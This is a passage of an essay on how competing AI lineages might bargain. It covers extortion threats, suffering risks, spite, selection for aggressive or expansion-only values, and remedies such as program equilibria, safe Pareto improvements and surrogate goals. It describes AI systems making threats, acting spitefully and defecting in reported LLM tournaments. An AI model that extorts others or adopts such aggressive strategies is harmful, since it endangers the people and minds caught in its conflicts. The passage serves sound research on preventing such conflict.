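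If no threats were carried out, only the linear views in the table would still imply that a mostly great future is hard to reach through trade. Forethought is very uncertain which view is right and concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. It thinks that, at worst, threats could make a future of bargaining and compromise worse than extinction.

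### Losing everything without a single executed threat

A threat that works does no direct harm, but it still transfers resources from those who care about something to those who don't. Suppose B is the lineage whose values humans would endorse, and it holds 40 units of energy. If A demands 4 units at a time and B always complies, B has nothing left after ten demands. No mind has suffered, but the hedge has still failed because the lineage with good values no longer controls any resources.

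Forethought suspects that groups with the right moral view are less likely than others to make threats. They would then lose resources to extortion without ever gaining any from it. The broader a lineage's concern for others, the more ways there are to threaten it. A lineage that cares about every mind that can suffer can be threatened with harm to any such mind, including minds that don't exist yet, while one that cares only about its own paperclips can be threatened only with losing them.

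Each payment also encourages further threats. Baumann notes that a target that pays $10,000 may lose far more than that, because everyone who hears about the payment learns that the target gives in to threats. Payments also make the extortionist richer and better able to threaten again.

### How seriously to take the risk

Researchers who prioritize reducing suffering tend to treat executed threats as one of the worst dangers of advanced AI. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. This suffering might be an unintended side effect of large projects, a result of natural processes, or deliberate, as it would be if a threat were carried out.

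An agent that causes suffering by accident may be willing to stop if an alternative serves its goals almost as well. But a threatener has a reason to choose outcomes that involve suffering, because the suffering gives the threat its force. This is one reason Baumann, in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, calls threats one of the most plausible ways s-risks could come about. Tomasik, who has long argued for giving priority to reducing suffering, wants rival movements to compromise partly for similar reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes giving agents an extra goal that they don't otherwise care about, so that threats target it instead of their original goals.

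The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that people with nearly any moral view can agree that reducing s-risks is good, all else equal. They disagree about what to give up for it. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority. He expects missed chances to create good things to be more common than the deliberate creation of bad ones, and he finds it hard to identify actions that reliably reduce s-risks. But he says he is far from certain.

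Nobody has good evidence about how likely executed threats are. Baumann lists it as an open question whether they are the most likely cause of very bad futures or so unlikely that other causes matter more. He also asks how much of the danger comes from extortion and how much from threats of retaliation. The two worry him about equally. Minds suffer when a threat is carried out, even if it was made in self-defence.

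Forethought says there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish work that might make people or AI systems more likely to use threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth. The secrecy may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the private work. The main public attempt to say when threats succeed is Baumann's set of ratios, which he describes as only a small first step.

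### Would rational agents ever carry out a threat?

A failed threat benefits nobody, which is one reason for optimism. Suppose a threatener and its target can predict each other perfectly. If the threatener predicts that the target will give in, it never has to carry out the threat. If it predicts that the target will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. Either way nobody suffers, though the target may still lose resources.

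A reader of Baumann's post on research priorities replied that a threatener could refuse to examine its target's code and commit to threatening regardless of what the target had already decided. The target could likewise commit to refusing without looking. This is the commitment race again, and agents may have good reason to stay ignorant, as DiGiovanni's server example showed. The reader also doubted that anyone could prove much about the behaviour of a very complicated AI system from its code.

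Without good predictions, a threatener can rationally make a threat that will probably fail. In the energy example, A gains 4 units if B pays and loses 1 if B refuses and A carries out the threat. If *p* is the chance that B pays, the threat is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) to A, which is positive whenever *p* is above one fifth. If *p* is a quarter, A gains 0.25 units on average and carries out the threat three times out of four. Since B thinks each execution is as bad as losing 50 units, the average harm to B from executions is 37.5 units.

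The less an agent loses by carrying out a threat, the less often the threat has to succeed to be worth making. When A minded the suffering a tenth as much as B did, A lost 6 units by carrying out the threat, so making it was worthwhile only if B would give in more than 60 percent of the time. The claim that rational agents rarely carry out threats is therefore strongest for agents that understand each other well and share some values, and weakest for lineages that think differently and want different things, which are the kind the hedge requires.

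### Refusing every threat

A target can also remove the motive for threats by never conceding. Baumann imagines terrorists who capture an American journalist and demand a $1 million ransom. The government may value the journalist's life at much more than that and still do better to refuse, because paying would fund the terrorists and encourage other groups to take hostages. He reports that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but that only the United States and Britain have kept it. He thinks refusing is the better policy because of the circumstances, not as a matter of principle. Armstrong also thinks refusing to negotiate with terrorists seems to have served governments fairly well.

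The policy works only if potential threateners believe in it before they commit to a threat. Baumann considers two agents that can each simulate the other perfectly. The target might refuse to concede, and the threatener would foresee this and give up. But the threatener might also commit to carrying out its threat, and the target would foresee this and concede. He finds no obvious reason to expect one outcome over the other.

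A policy of refusing threats can do great harm if it fails. Suppose that giving in would eventually make B lose all 40 of its units, as in the example of the ten demands, and that each threat A carries out is as bad for B as losing 50 units. B does better to refuse if it expects A to carry out fewer than 0.8 threats on average, which seems a reasonable bet if B's refusal is believable. If each carried-out threat were 100 times worse, B should refuse only if it expects fewer than 0.008, or about a 1 in 125 chance of a single one. A rule that makes sense for hostages and ransoms could be reckless when the threat is to create an enormous number of suffering minds. Those minds would also bear most of the harm from B's refusal, without having agreed to it.

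A target also needs to know what counts as a threat. If B refuses every request for payment that mentions something bad, it will turn down honest trades, including payments to factions that really would have used the painful programs anyway. If it refuses only requests it considers unfair, it needs a rule for fairness, and Kokotajlo's two AGIs went to war because their rules differed.

### What a threat costs the threatener

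Threats become less attractive if making them or carrying them out harms the threatener. A threatener may lose the chance to trade with its target, and others may stop trusting it. These losses are often larger than the resources it spends. Baumann expects that threats damage the threatener's reputation in most cases but is far from sure, because a mafia or a school bully can gain respect by being ruthless. Among many lineages, carrying out one threat could make the next one more believable.

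Retaliation can raise the cost much further. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if Alice presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs her 2,500 dollars instead of 500, so the threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above 71 percent, compared with 33 percent before. If she presses anyway, Bob loses 11,000 dollars instead of 10,000. His button therefore makes threats rarer but more destructive when carried out. Baumann adds that preparing to retaliate may look the same as preparing to extort, which could alarm lineages that had no hostile plans.

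With many lineages, a single target could also face more threats. Baumann describes a "threat auction", in which extortionists try to outdo each other with worse threats. The target can't meet every demand, so some extortionists may carry out their threats. He doubts that such auctions would work well, because a target facing many demands has more to gain from refusing them all, and extortionists should foresee this.

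Retaliation is hardest for the lineages that most need it. A lineage that cares about all minds can't threaten to make A's digital minds suffer without threatening something it cares about itself, and A would know that. It could still threaten A's energy supply or data centres, but only if it were strong enough to reach them.

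## Does competition between lineages favour aggressive ones?

The earlier sections covered how lineages with given values would bargain. Competition also affects which values survive. Developers keep the models that sell well or score highly and use them to build successors, and a lineage that gains energy can run more copies of itself. If aggression helps a lineage in either of these ways, a world that starts with mostly peaceful lineages may not stay mostly peaceful.

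### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Suppose developers rank several systems and copy only the best. A system can rise in the ranking by raising its own score or by lowering its rivals' scores. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who wrote about such behaviour in 1970, used "spite" to mean a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more.

Suppose N lineages compete, and each one's success depends on how far its resources exceed the average of the others'. If lineage A destroys 10 units of B's resources, the average of A's N − 1 rivals falls by 10/(N − 1), which helps A as much as gaining that many units would. Destroying one unit of a rival's resources is therefore worth as much to A as gaining 1/(N − 1) units, so harming a rival helps more when there are fewer competitors. Mark Schaffer worked out the consequences of this kind of selection for finite populations in 1988.

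Spite also makes deals harder. In the energy example, each lineage would accept any share of the 100 units above the 35 it expects from a fight. If a lineage is spiteful and subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own, it values the fight at 35 − 0.25 × 35 = 26.25 and a deal that gives it x units at x − 0.25(100 − x). It would then accept only a deal that gives it more than 41 units.

| Number of lineages | Weight on a rival's loss | Most that A would pay to destroy 10 of B's units | Shares for A that both prefer to a fight |
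|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | None; an even split is only as good as fighting |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 41 to 59 |
| 100 | about 0.01 | about 0.1 | 35.3 to 64.7 |

A few large lineages therefore have much more reason for spite than many small ones. This counts against the earlier worry that each added lineage makes it more likely that one of them will attack.

The calculation assumes that only relative success matters, that all N lineages compete with one another, and that B can't retaliate. If a lineage's growth depends only on its own resources, spite only wastes A's resources. With five lineages, the three bystanders also gain from B's loss without giving up anything themselves, so A falls behind them even as it pulls ahead of B.

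The standard model of evolution, in which strategies spread when they earn more than the population average, rules out spite. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a variant by Morgan and Steglitz in which selection depends on local outcomes and spite can spread. Simulations in *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) also support the link between spite and population size. Agents played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it and leave both with nothing. Under strong selection, spite was rarer among 100 agents than among 10 or 20.

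More capable agents might be better at noticing when spite is advantageous. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) cites studies, with the caveat that they are not strong evidence, in which young children tried to get the most points even in games that rewarded beating the other player. Older children were better at distinguishing those games from ones that rewarded getting the most points.

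### Preferences that make fighting more attractive

Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for spite and other preferences that make an agent less averse to fighting. In extreme cases, an agent might care only about making its rival worse off, or might prefer punishing a rival forever to accepting any settlement but its own favourite. Clifton thinks these cases are unlikely. Milder versions, including a taste for risk, still narrow the bargaining range and so make every other cause of war more dangerous.

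Training could produce aggressive or vengeful preferences if it rewards systems for beating opponents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of AI systems and warns that competitive training could favour traits such as vengefulness and aggression. A system could also learn these preferences from people. If it infers what someone wants from how they behave in an argument, it may adopt a grudge that the person would reject after calming down.

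Hostility towards outsiders can spread when it is combined with altruism within the group. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Their simulated early humans could be altruistic towards their own group, hostile to other groups, both or neither. Each trait left the individual who had it worse off, and neither would have lasted alone. They could spread together because hostility led to wars, which groups with many altruists tended to win. An AI lineage might have the altruism from the start. A person who dies for the group leaves fewer children, but a copy that shuts down to help its lineage may lose nothing it cares about if the other copies share its aims.

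Selection can also favour stubbornness. In the game with demands of 0.4 and 0.6, the larger demand was the better choice if the chance of a clash was below one third, or below 0.8 if a clash did no more damage than the fight over energy. Lineages that always demand 0.6 would therefore spread among lineages that always demand 0.4 until they made up one third of the population, or 80 percent if clashes were the milder kind. The milder clashes destroy more of the resource overall, about 0.19 per meeting on average compared with 0.11, because 64 percent of meetings end in a clash.

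Flexible bargainers could do better by yielding only to stubborn ones, but telling the two types apart takes effort. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, found that some stubborn types persist if being fully rational carries even a tiny disadvantage.

### What favours cooperators

Rivals that meet repeatedly have a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

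Now suppose the game ends after each round with probability p. The other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating earns 3/p points on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperation is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, but at p = 0.75, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

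Reputation extends this protection to strangers. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), AI agents could see how their peers had recently behaved before deciding how much to give them. Over many generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but the experiment showed that the same rules can sustain cooperation in one lineage and not in another.

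Freedom to choose partners also helps, because a lineage that cheats loses future trade if others can go elsewhere. This works better with many lineages than with two, and less well when two lineages want the same star, since neither can avoid the other by trading with someone else. A reputation for ruthlessness can also be an advantage, as it is for Baumann's mafia.

### Tournaments between AI models

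Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Most began with 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The other two were models from Google and OpenAI. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other, and strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase while weak ones lost them. Across all seven tournaments, the models made 31,949 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

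The table gives results for the more advanced pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | Gemini agents at the end (from 2) | GPT-4o mini agents at the end (from 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When matches were very short, Gemini defected almost every time and took over. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting. With only these two strategies left, almost every round earned each player 1 point instead of 3, so selection for high scores had produced a low-scoring population.

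Gemini seems to have gained more from adapting to the situation and punishing cheats than it would have from constant aggression. In another tournament, the 20 agents included four each of Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and a match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated more than 92 percent of the time. Gemini finished with six agents, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. After an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63 percent of the time and Gemini only 9 percent.

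These tournaments are weak evidence about lineages. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each one only once, with few agents and small models that newer ones have overtaken. Their instructions told every model to maximise its own score, so the experiment measured how the models played rather than what they valued. The agents also couldn't threaten one another, as models can in simulated crises, or destroy a rival's resources.

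Later studies used newer models and many more runs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Twelve simulated agents then played these strategies against one another, and the simulation copied high scorers more often than low scorers until all twelve had the same attitude.

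When the three attitudes started with equal shares, cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression won between 2 and 27 percent of runs, less than its starting share of a third. It won more often, in 52 to 77 percent of runs, when two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping by mistake. Even then, it beat its starting share in only three of the twelve combinations. Mistakes hurt cooperators because an accidental defection can set off a cycle of retaliation.

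*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test on models from four Chinese laboratories. With equal starting shares and the standard prompt, aggression won least often for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, in 1 percent of runs, and most often for DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 9 percent. The average was 5 percent, the same as for the four Western models, so a lineage's laboratory may predict its conduct better than its country does. But each population in both studies contained strategies from only one model, so neither study shows which laboratory's lineage would beat another's.

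Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users with a mix of AI models. Each user had an assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants played three games, in which they could pay into a common fund, help to prevent a disaster or harvest a shared resource. Users tended to copy the set-ups of others who earned more.

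In groups of 64, selfish assistants made up 81 to 91 percent of the final population. Total earnings were 4 to 23 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best, compared with 57 to 91 percent in groups of 4. The assistants could see how many others had cooperated, but not who, and they couldn't communicate, so neither reputation nor choice of partner could protect cooperators.

This need not conflict with the argument that spite pays most when there are few competitors, because Willis and colleagues varied how many agents shared each game while keeping 512 users in competition overall. If both results carry over to lineages, the safest arrangement would have many lineages competing but only a few involved in any one dispute. Problems that involve every lineage, such as a common law, would remain hard.

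### Value systems that only want to grow

Even peaceful competition can erode the diversity hedge. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other spends a little on what it cares about and grows by 4 percent. After 100 years the second holds about 28 percent of the total, and after 500 years less than 1 percent. If the second lineage's values are satiable, it may still have all it needs. But such a shift in power can also lead the declining side to attack early.

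In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values have built-in disadvantages. The usual reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values can copy whatever works for others. Someone who wants a universe of happy minds can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser does, then use them differently.

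Carlsmith thinks this may fail against "locust-like" value systems, which want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. A paperclip maximiser needs galaxies to make paperclips, so it would gladly agree with its rivals not to waste them. A locust has no reason to sign such an agreement, because it wants to burn galaxies. Better commitments and more openness could prevent many wars, but they don't help against locusts.

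Other disadvantages are less extreme. Agents with good values may refuse to lie, may have fragile humans to protect, and may stop to reflect while others act. A lineage that doesn't mind if its successors' values drift doesn't have to spend resources preventing it. Carlsmith also expects agents with any value system to face some pressure to start wanting power for its own sake.

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts or to limit how fast lineages may grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of this, at least against locusts, but he calls the control it would require scary. That control could become totalitarian, or end learning and experiment. It would also be a step back towards the single point of failure that the hedge is meant to avoid.

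How urgent this is depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defence is easier, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He also doubts that a locust world would be worthless, because locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and win wars, and any mind that reflects on itself might be conscious. He still thinks a very bad outcome from unrestrained competition is plausible enough that we shouldn't risk it.

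A member of the audience suggested allowing every value system except locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values had an unfair advantage, but said that each of the other disadvantages would need checking first. Competitive strength also may not form a single ranking. He said that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so a rule that excludes today's most dangerous values might miss those that would win under different conditions.

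## What could make bargaining between lineages safer?

Stopping anyone from creating a dangerous lineage could require more control than Carlsmith thinks is safe. A less drastic option is to change how lineages bargain. AI systems might do this better than states do, because they may be able to show each other the code that will decide their actions. Some proposals use this ability to make deals possible, while others try to limit the damage when deals fail.

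### Programs that read each other's code

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each player submit a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching.

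The same method works in other games. The shared program contains a plan for every player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, provided each gets at least what it could secure against the harshest punishment.

Players can do worse when they have to choose independently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two players each either fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Players who choose independently can expect at most about 3.1 each if their expected payoffs are equal. If they toss a coin to decide who fights and who gives way, each can expect 5. They don't need a referee, because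 each can pick heads or tails in secret and let the first player win if the picks match. Their commitments then force the loser to give way, which Powell thought a lottery over an indivisible prize would need.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough set of conditional commitments, two players can sustain any average result that gives each at least what it can secure alone. Each player also remains free to make no commitment. But the commitments need careful wording, because if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by 50 dollars, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment, not the resulting price. They add that their commitments are mathematical constructs, which may not be natural in real life.

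These results don't determine which deal the players will choose. In the fighting game, conditional commitments can sustain any split of 10 points from 5 each to 8 for one player and 2 for the other. If each player's program accepts only the split that gives that player 8, both fight and get 2 each. Lineages that disagree about fairness could therefore still fight even if they read each other's code perfectly.

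Tennenholtz's programs are also "very brittle", according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two programs that behave identically but differ by a single space are not exact copies, so they punish each other. Programs that run each other and respond to the other's behavior are less brittle. Programs can also use the conditional disclosure that Clifton describes, as in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*.

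### Keeping the demands but replacing the war

Suppose lineages A and B each send an AI delegate to divide 100 units of energy. As in the earlier game, each delegate demands either 40 or 60 units. If both demand 60, they fight a war that destroys everything. Neither lineage knows how the delegates will bargain, and neither wants to tell its own delegate to ask for less, because the other side could take advantage.

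The lineages could instead change what happens after a clash. If both delegates demand 60, they would hold a limited fight that uses up 40 units and leaves each side with 30. But the delegates must bargain as if a clash would still leave each side with nothing. The table gives A's units first and B's second.

| Demands | Result before the change | Result the delegates bargain as if they faced | Actual result after the change |
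|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 40 and 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |

Since the delegates bargain as if nothing had changed, they make the same demands as before. If those demands are compatible, both lineages get what they would have got anyway. If the demands clash, each gets 30 units instead of none. So neither lineage can end up worse off, whatever the delegates demand.

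Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 and called it a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and "safe" means that this holds whatever strategies the agents started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk stresses that the two sides don't need to agree on a fair division, and that neither has to lower its demands and become easier to exploit.

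The argument depends on the delegates treating the new game like the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalizes this assumption. If two games have the same structure under different names, and neither contains a move that is always worse than another, players will play them in matching ways. A delegate that noticed the lower stakes and took more risks would violate this assumption.

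The paper also describes an alternative in which the parties play a "token game" and use a formula to turn its result into a real outcome. In an example about a disputed seaway, a payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2. This raises every payoff below 5 but doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so the parties have no reason to bargain differently. A court could check afterwards whether they carried out the result.

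*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who sets the rules for others. For example, the rule-maker might have to decide whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or a game that pays them 5 dollars each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be hard to predict. But sometimes one game is better for both players no matter how they would have played the other, so the rule-maker can choose it without predicting their play.

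### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether agents would choose to use such improvements. Unlike the lineages in the table, its agents estimate how others will behave and pick whatever seems best given those estimates. In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second is the reverse. The third is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. If each assistant expects the other to give way, each insists on its own person's favourite slot and no meeting takes place.

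A renegotiation program could prevent this. Each agent keeps its original program as a default and adds a procedure around it:

1. Check whether the other agent also uses a renegotiation program. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that result is wasteful, propose one that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the two proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, accept the default result.

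The assistants might both propose the third slot, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a grimmer example, in which two AI systems bargain over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, and the second will trigger a doomsday device if they can't agree. Their renegotiation programs could replace that outcome with one they both prefer, in which both still try to seize power but the device isn't triggered.

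An agent seems to lose nothing by adding this renegotiation procedure, as long as other agents don't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. If the other side refuses, or proposes something different, the agent gets its default result. If the proposals match, it does at least as well as it would have by default.

But A might propose one improvement and B another, and they would then face the same bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each agent submit a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other's program. In the game with demands of 40 and 60, A could accept any result that gives B exactly 40 units and A between 40 and 60. B could accept any result that gives A exactly 40 and B between 40 and 60. The only result in both sets is 40 units each, so it replaces the war.

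Each side then gets what it would have got by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent always has a program that guarantees it this much and that it likes at least as well as its original program. In general, the guaranteed payoff is the lowest the agent gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

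A more generous offer might give B less reason to back down. If A were willing to give B 45 units after a clash, B would do better by clashing than by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents don't always have an incentive to go beyond the guarantee.

The guarantee's value depends on how much a side would lose by conceding fully. If either side could demand all 100 units, a side that conceded fully would get nothing, and the guarantee would only rule out results worse than that. This could still prevent the worst threats from being carried out, but it would do little to help a lineage that needs some resources to survive.

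The proof assumes that agents can read each other's code exactly, verify that a program has the right form, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for renegotiating or for adding the fallback result to their sets. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this will always be true. An agent that fears exploitation might judge a rival's program by rough signs instead of its details, such as whether it belongs to the kind of agent that renegotiates, and bargain harder against that kind. The fallback could also make a rival more aggressive in the renegotiation, since it would have little to lose if that failed.

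### Inflated demands and early mistakes

Making clashes less destructive can tempt bargainers to demand more, as graduated punishment can. In the equilibrium of the original game, the delegates clash one time in nine, and each lineage's expected payoff is 40 units. If a clash leaves each side with 30 units and the delegates bargain as before, that payoff rises to about 43.

But if the delegates take the milder clash into account, demanding 60 is the better choice as long as the chance that the other demands 60 is below two thirds, rather than one third. In the new equilibrium, they clash in four games out of nine, and each lineage expects 40 again, because the more frequent demands for 60 cancel the whole gain from the milder clash.

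Other agents will therefore want evidence that a rival has not raised its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two tests. The simpler one requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. A renegotiation program can meet this test because it works out the default result before it looks for a better one. The stricter test also requires that the agent would not have demanded less if it had not expected its counterpart to take part. This is harder to check because it depends on what the agent or its developers were thinking when they chose the demand. The Center has not decided whether the stricter test is necessary.

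Choosing among improvements also remains difficult because A and B may disagree about how to share any gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. Oesterheld has raised a related doubt about the starting point. An improvement may make everyone better off than some default strategies would, but this doesn't explain why an agent should compare it with those strategies rather than another plan.

Developers could also rule out such improvements by accident. Suppose they strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the surviving system could never get approval for a change that would make its next conflict less harmful. The Center suggests an exception for such changes when the system can't reach anyone to ask. Early commitments to particular demands could also close off options, as in a commitment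 race.

The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. In its researchers' informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even with a lot of context. They plan to look for cases where models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements.

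### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes the money and Bob's business suffers.

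Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she loses nothing by changing her threat. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

Alice has no strong reason to prefer the new threat if both work equally well and cost her the same. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this might backfire if Alice didn't understand the surrogate goal and threatened the advertisements anyway. He could also make the new threat cheaper for her. If his agent reacted to her burning 90 dollars as it would to 100 dollars of advertisements, she would save 10 dollars whenever she carried out the threat.

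In the earlier example, A threatened to create suffering minds unless B handed over 4 units of energy. Suppose B adopts a surrogate goal, so that A threatens to waste 1 unit of its own energy instead. B gives in just as often, and A gains as much as before. The average harm to B from executed threats falls from 37.5 units to zero, and no minds suffer. But B still hands over 4 units a quarter of the time. A surrogate goal therefore protects the victims of threats but doesn't stop a lineage with good values from losing its resources to extortion.

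A threatener loses nothing when its target adopts a surrogate goal, so it can accept this more easily than a policy of refusing all threats. The target also doesn't need to work out whether a threat is likely to succeed. But the threatener must believe that the target really cares about the surrogate, such as burned money. The order of decisions may matter too. If the target settles its bargaining policy before adopting the surrogate goal, it will choose its demands while it has nothing at stake in the new threats, and so will have less reason to be cautious.

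### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for an advertisement in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that models didn't give in to every threat.

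The aim was for a model with the surrogate goal to give in to money-burning threats as often as the original model gave in to ordinary ones. The researchers tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asked a model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into the ordinary version, and then asked for a response to the translation. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model that decided whether to give in never saw any mention of burning money.
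- The fourth method was the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, and the three-step procedure came a close second. Both did much better than the simple prompt with every model tested, and both left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, because an agent that worried about burning money in everyday life would be a nuisance. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, while the other methods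 had little or no effect. The researchers therefore favour the three-step procedure.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but the fine-tuning dates from April 2024 and used GPT-3.5, which was already old. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might do better, or they might resist being told to care about something pointless.

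The scenarios were also simple, because the target could only give in or refuse. In practice, Bob might respond to negative advertisements with positive ones, and it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be. The protection depends on a threatening agent believing in the surrogate goal and changing its threat, but the experiments tested only how targets respond.

### Contracts that AI agents write themselves

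Surrogate goals and milder clashes limit the damage when bargaining fails. Contracts could make more bargains succeed by assuring each side that the other will keep its word. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026) with a game called CT-Bench. Two AI players try to cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Each player has two green chips for the start and the goal, but the rest of one player's chips are all red and the other's are all blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5.

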